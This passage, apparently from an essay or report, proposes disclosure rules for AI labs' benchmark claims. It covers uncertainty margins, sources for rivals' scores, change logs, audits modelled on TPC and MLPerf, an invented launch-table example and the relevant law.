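With a margin of error, readers could tell when a lead is too small to mean much. Labs rarely include one in a launch table, although Arena and Epoch AI publish them with their own results. Calculating one takes little work once a lab has the answers to each question.

In *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, Oh (2026) argues that researchers should also weaken their claims when the evidence is weak. Oh took up to 20 of the top models on each of ten public leaderboards and compared every pair. Oh then tested whether the model with the better average passed three checks.

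1. Its average lead had to be more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the lead across tasks.
2. It had to win on more than 60% of the tasks.
3. It had to stay ahead after the removal of the fifth of the tasks that favoured it most.

Oh reports that more than half of the pairs failed at least one check, and pooling all ten leaderboards gives about 52%. The share was highest, at 75%, on the leaderboard for models that forecast time series. It was lower on the two leaderboards for general language models. MMLU had the lowest share of the ten, at 39%, and LiveBench had one of the lowest, at 44%.

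On MMLU, failures were most common among the top ten models, the ones most likely to appear in advertisements. The top two models were only 0.07 points apart. Oh suggests that authors write "ranks first on this benchmark" instead of "state-of-the-art" and say how many tasks the model won.

A failed check doesn't necessarily mean a lead is due to luck. One model may be much better at law and slightly worse at everything else, and a customer who wants the best average could reasonably choose it. Oh accepts this but says the author should then claim only the best average.

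A lab that had to state the uncertainty in its scores could still find an extra half a point, but the gain would be less valuable because the launch post would have to describe the two AI models as roughly equal. In Degeorge and colleagues' model of executives' pay, the equivalent would be a smaller bonus for reaching the earnings threshold, which makes fewer gaps worth closing.

### Giving a source for rivals' scores

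Target management is easiest when readers can't tell where a rival's score came from. A launch table should list who measured each rival's score, when, and with which harness and effort setting. The date matters because a company can change the model behind a name without announcing it, so two tests of the same product may involve different models.

According to Forlini, labs usually take rivals' scores from published leaderboards. Those scores may come from different settings than the lab's own, but rerunning every model is expensive and gives the lab control over the score it has to beat. The best compromise is to print both the published score and the lab's own measurement when both exist. If a rival published 78.9% and the lab measured 77.8%, readers could see whether the choice of figure changes which model leads.

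Nobody appears to have measured how this rule affects AI launches. It would probably prevent the most obvious unequal comparisons, but a lab could still choose a weak rival to compare against. A stricter version would require the table to include the best public score from any other lab.

### Logging changes

Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Forlini that companies that revise a score should report what changed about the test. A log could give the old and new scores, the date, and which of the things Chen mentioned had changed: the model version, its settings and compute limits, the harness, or the grading.

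Such a log would have spared readers a lot of guessing about Astra's hallucination rate, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Reuel and Hardy, the Stanford researchers, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical document for Astra doesn't give the number of test items. If there were 200, the standard error at 4.2% would be about 1.4 points, so the drop to 2% could be due to luck. If there were 5,000, the standard error would be about 0.3 points, and the drop would almost certainly be too large to be luck.

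The US register of clinical trials is a useful precedent because it keeps earlier versions of each entry. Researchers can use them to see when a trial changed its main outcome. The record doesn't prevent such changes, but it lets outsiders count how many were favourable.

US companies must tell investors promptly when they decide their earlier accounts are no longer reliable. Epoch AI already keeps a log for its own benchmarks. Keeping a log would be among the easiest of these rules to follow, and it would discourage labs from rerunning a test after publication just to gain a fraction of a point.

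### Bringing in an auditor

In the 1980s, database companies had an argument similar to the current one about AI scores, because each company measured the speed of its own systems in its own way. In 1988 they formed the Transaction Processing Performance Council, or TPC. Before a company publishes a TPC result, an approved auditor checks it, and the company must release a detailed report on the system. The report includes the system's price, to keep companies from winning with machines too expensive for anyone to buy.

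The TPC also controls how companies advertise. In 2009 it fined Oracle $10,000 for advertising that it beat IBM before it had published a result to support the claim. The fine was trivial for Oracle, but the TPC also told it to withdraw the advertisement.

MLPerf, a set of tests of how fast computer systems train and run AI models, relies more on competitors to check results. Companies submit their code and settings along with their results, and other participants can examine them before publication. Everyone in the "closed" division must run an equivalent model under the same rules, while the "open" division allows more freedom. This separation serves much the same purpose as reconciling a special score to a standard one.

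These systems mostly measure speed and cost, which are easier to audit than a language model's ability. Someone auditing an AI lab's scores would need access to the lab's model, harness and records, and would have to keep the test questions secret. The auditor could confirm that the lab ran the model it described, as many times as it said, but couldn't easily tell whether the lab had trained towards the test.

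An auditor could check a random sample of scores instead of all of them. If a lab has raised three of the 30 scores in its launch table, an auditor who picks five at random has a 43% chance of including at least one of the three, and one who picks ten has a 72% chance. The auditor would then need to examine the records of every run, because a retest alone often can't distinguish a raised score from a lucky one.

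### What benchmark papers disclose

Current practice falls far short of these rules. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, became interested in the problem when they found two SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for what seemed to be the same model. They spent an afternoon with both reports and still couldn't decide which score to cite.

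They graded 12 papers that introduced well-known benchmarks. Eight of the papers introduced benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, and four introduced older tests of single answers. Each paper got 0, 0.5 or 1 for each type of information. The table shows the averages.

| Information | Agent benchmarks | Older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks and grading | 0.56 | 1.00 |
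| Harness | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings and number of attempts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Types of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers gave the cost of running the models or identified the exact software environment. Some named a package of software, but its maintainers could later change the contents without changing the name.

The harness grade of 0.44 slightly raises the agent papers' average of 0.38, though Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that it lowers it. Most of the gap comes from cost, the description of the benchmark, and the types of failure.

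One person did all the grading, and some choices were debatable. The papers also describe new benchmarks, so their grades don't show how well labs' launch posts would do. Still, the grades suggest that poor disclosure is common even when the writers have no rival's score to beat. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements, and concluded that having the harness record the details automatically would be more effective than making reviewers stricter. To do this, they wrote additions of about 30 lines for two existing harnesses.

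### A disclosure for an invented launch

The table below applies the rules to one benchmark of 500 coding tasks. An invented lab, Northlight, is launching a model called Tern 3, whose main rival is Cormorant 5.

| Item | Northlight's disclosure |
|---|---|
| Named in advance | Yes, five weeks before launch. All 12 named benchmarks reported |
| Tasks | All 500, version 2.1 |
| Standard score | 78.4%, with the benchmark's own harness and default effort |
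| Special score | 82.1%, with Northlight's harness and maximum effort |
| Reconciliation | 78.4 + 2.2 for the harness + 1.5 for effort = 82.1 |
| Runs | Eight made and eight averaged for each score |
| Uncertainty | Standard error of 1.8 points for the standard score |
| Variants considered | Four, scoring 76.9%, 77.5%, 78.0% and 78.4%. The last is on sale |
| Cormorant 5 | 78.9% from its developer, 77.8% in Northlight's test, both at standard settings |
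| Cost per task | $1.90 for the standard score, $6.40 for the special one |
| Changes | Standard score lowered from 79.0% two days after launch, when Northlight corrected the grading of three tasks |
| Audit | An outside firm checked the records for this benchmark and two others, chosen at random |

Without these rules, Northlight could have printed 82.1% beside 78.9% and claimed a 3.2-point lead. The rules let a reader see that, at standard settings, Tern 3 is either 0.6 points ahead of Cormorant 5 or 0.5 points behind, depending on who tested Cormorant 5. Either difference is much smaller than the uncertainty, so the models are about level. Tern 3 may still be the better choice for a customer willing to use Northlight's harness and pay over three times as much per task.

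Northlight's 16 runs would cost 500 × 8 × ($1.90 + $6.40) = $33,200. If each of the 12 benchmarks cost that much, the total would be about $400,000, not including tests of the rival or the rejected variants. A leading lab could easily afford that, but a university group or a small company might not.

### What the law requires

No general US or EU law requires a disclosure like Northlight's. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework that organisations document their test sets, metrics and tools, but the framework is voluntary.

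The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document their evaluation methods and results. A code of practice from July 2025 gives them a way to comply, but its detailed testing rules concern severe risks, and most of the documentation goes to regulators. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish information about how they assess catastrophic risks and prohibits materially false statements about those risks. A lab could comply with these rules and still choose the most flattering harness for a coding benchmark.

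Consumer-protection law is more relevant because it covers misleading advertising in general. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Workado for advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the agency, independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises medical records for hospitals, over its claim of a very low rate of severe errors. The settlement required the company to explain what such metrics mean and how it calculates them.

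In these cases, the authorities considered the claims false or unsupported. If a lab got a half-point lead by using a favourable harness and disclosed the harness, its claim would be much harder to challenge, because it did measure that score.

A lab that sells shares to the public also risks being sued by investors. In the US, they can sue over a misleading claim in a registration statement like Anthropic's, often without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For a claim in a launch post, they would usually have to show intent or recklessness. In both cases, they would also have to show that the claim would matter to a reasonable investor, and a lead of 0.3 points on one benchmark rarely would. A false claim to have the best model might matter more if customers had relied on it.

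Regulation G covers only financial figures, but in 2020 the SEC issued guidance on other metrics that companies use to explain their results, such as numbers of users. Under the guidance, companies should define each metric, explain how they calculate it, and consider disclosing any important change in the method. A listed lab that used benchmark scores to explain its results would have good reason to do the same.

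### Where management might move

When a rule restricts one way of managing a reported number, people can switch to another. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that US firms increasingly managed their accruals until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and did so less afterwards. They managed real activities, for example by cutting research to raise profit, less and less before the Act and more after it. The jump at zero earnings faded in those years, but that doesn't mean firms had stopped managing their earnings.

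Regulation G had a similar side effect. Kolev and colleagues divided the costs that firms left out of adjusted earnings into "special items", which investors expect to be one-off, and everything else. After the SEC intervened, special items became better predictors of later costs, which suggests that firms began to label ordinary costs as special. Black and colleagues found that firms became less likely to leave out some recurring costs, such as depreciation, and more likely to leave out others, such as interest and tax. They also cite studies that found some firms stopped publishing adjusted earnings when one-off gains made their official earnings look better.

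Labs might respond to rules on measurement by training towards the test. Suppose a lab is half a point behind on a benchmark, and a narrow lead would be worth $1 million to it. It could close the gap with $50,000 of extra evaluation runs or $700,000 of extra training. Without rules, it would choose the runs. If a rule exposed the extra runs, the training would still be worthwhile. If the lead were worth only $500,000 under the same rule, the lab would accept being behind.

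Rules on measurement would therefore probably reduce score management overall, but what remained would be more expensive and harder to detect. It might also do more harm, because training towards the test can weaken a model's other abilities. Unlike selecting the best of 20 runs, though, some of that training would make the model better at useful tasks.

The best protection against training towards a test is to use questions the lab hasn't seen. A benchmark's creators could keep a secret set and publish each model's score on both the secret and the public questions. The secret set needs new questions for each round of testing, because a lab may see the old ones when outsiders run them through its services.

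### Should disclosure be compulsory?

Cost is a reasonable objection to compulsory rules. Northlight's $400,000 would be a small part of a large lab's launch budget, but the same rules could discourage a small developer from publishing any scores. A law could exempt small developers or require full details only when a lab advertises that its model beats a rival.

Benchmarks also go out of date quickly. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified less than three months after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all reported scores on it when launching new models. A law that named particular benchmarks would soon force labs to report scores on tests that were no longer useful. Regulation G avoids this problem because it applies to any adjusted figure a company chooses to publish. A rule for AI labs could similarly apply to any benchmark score in a launch post.

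Under that design, a lab could still avoid the rule by publishing no scores. Listed firms can't do this, because they must report their official earnings. Most labs would probably keep publishing scores for the publicity, but some might replace them with vaguer claims that are harder to check.

Most people who use AI can't run a careful comparison of models, so they rely on published scores, as investors and journalists do. Large customers may not need the rules, because they can test models on their own work, which is better evidence for them than any launch table. But even they need some way to decide which models to test. It is wasteful for all these people to find out separately how many runs a lab made when the lab could tell everyone.

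More disclosure could also overwhelm readers with detail. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, argues that language models have made large records of failed experiments worth keeping, because software can now search them. The same would apply to records of discarded runs. Lee also warns that publishing many poorly organised failures would add noise, so labs would need a common format and a short main table.

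The case for compulsory rules would be stronger if someone had shown that labs manage their scores to narrowly beat rivals. For now, the rules that are easiest to follow make the most sense: stating the number of runs, giving a source for rivals' scores, printing a standard score beside a special one, and logging changes. These would help readers compare models even if every lab were honest.

Labs may hesitate to adopt these rules alone, since a lab that publishes only its standard score will look worse than a rival that publishes its best. But benchmark and leaderboard operators can act without a law or an agreement between labs. Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that a leaderboard could ask for a completed disclosure form with every score and show next to each result which details the lab supplied.
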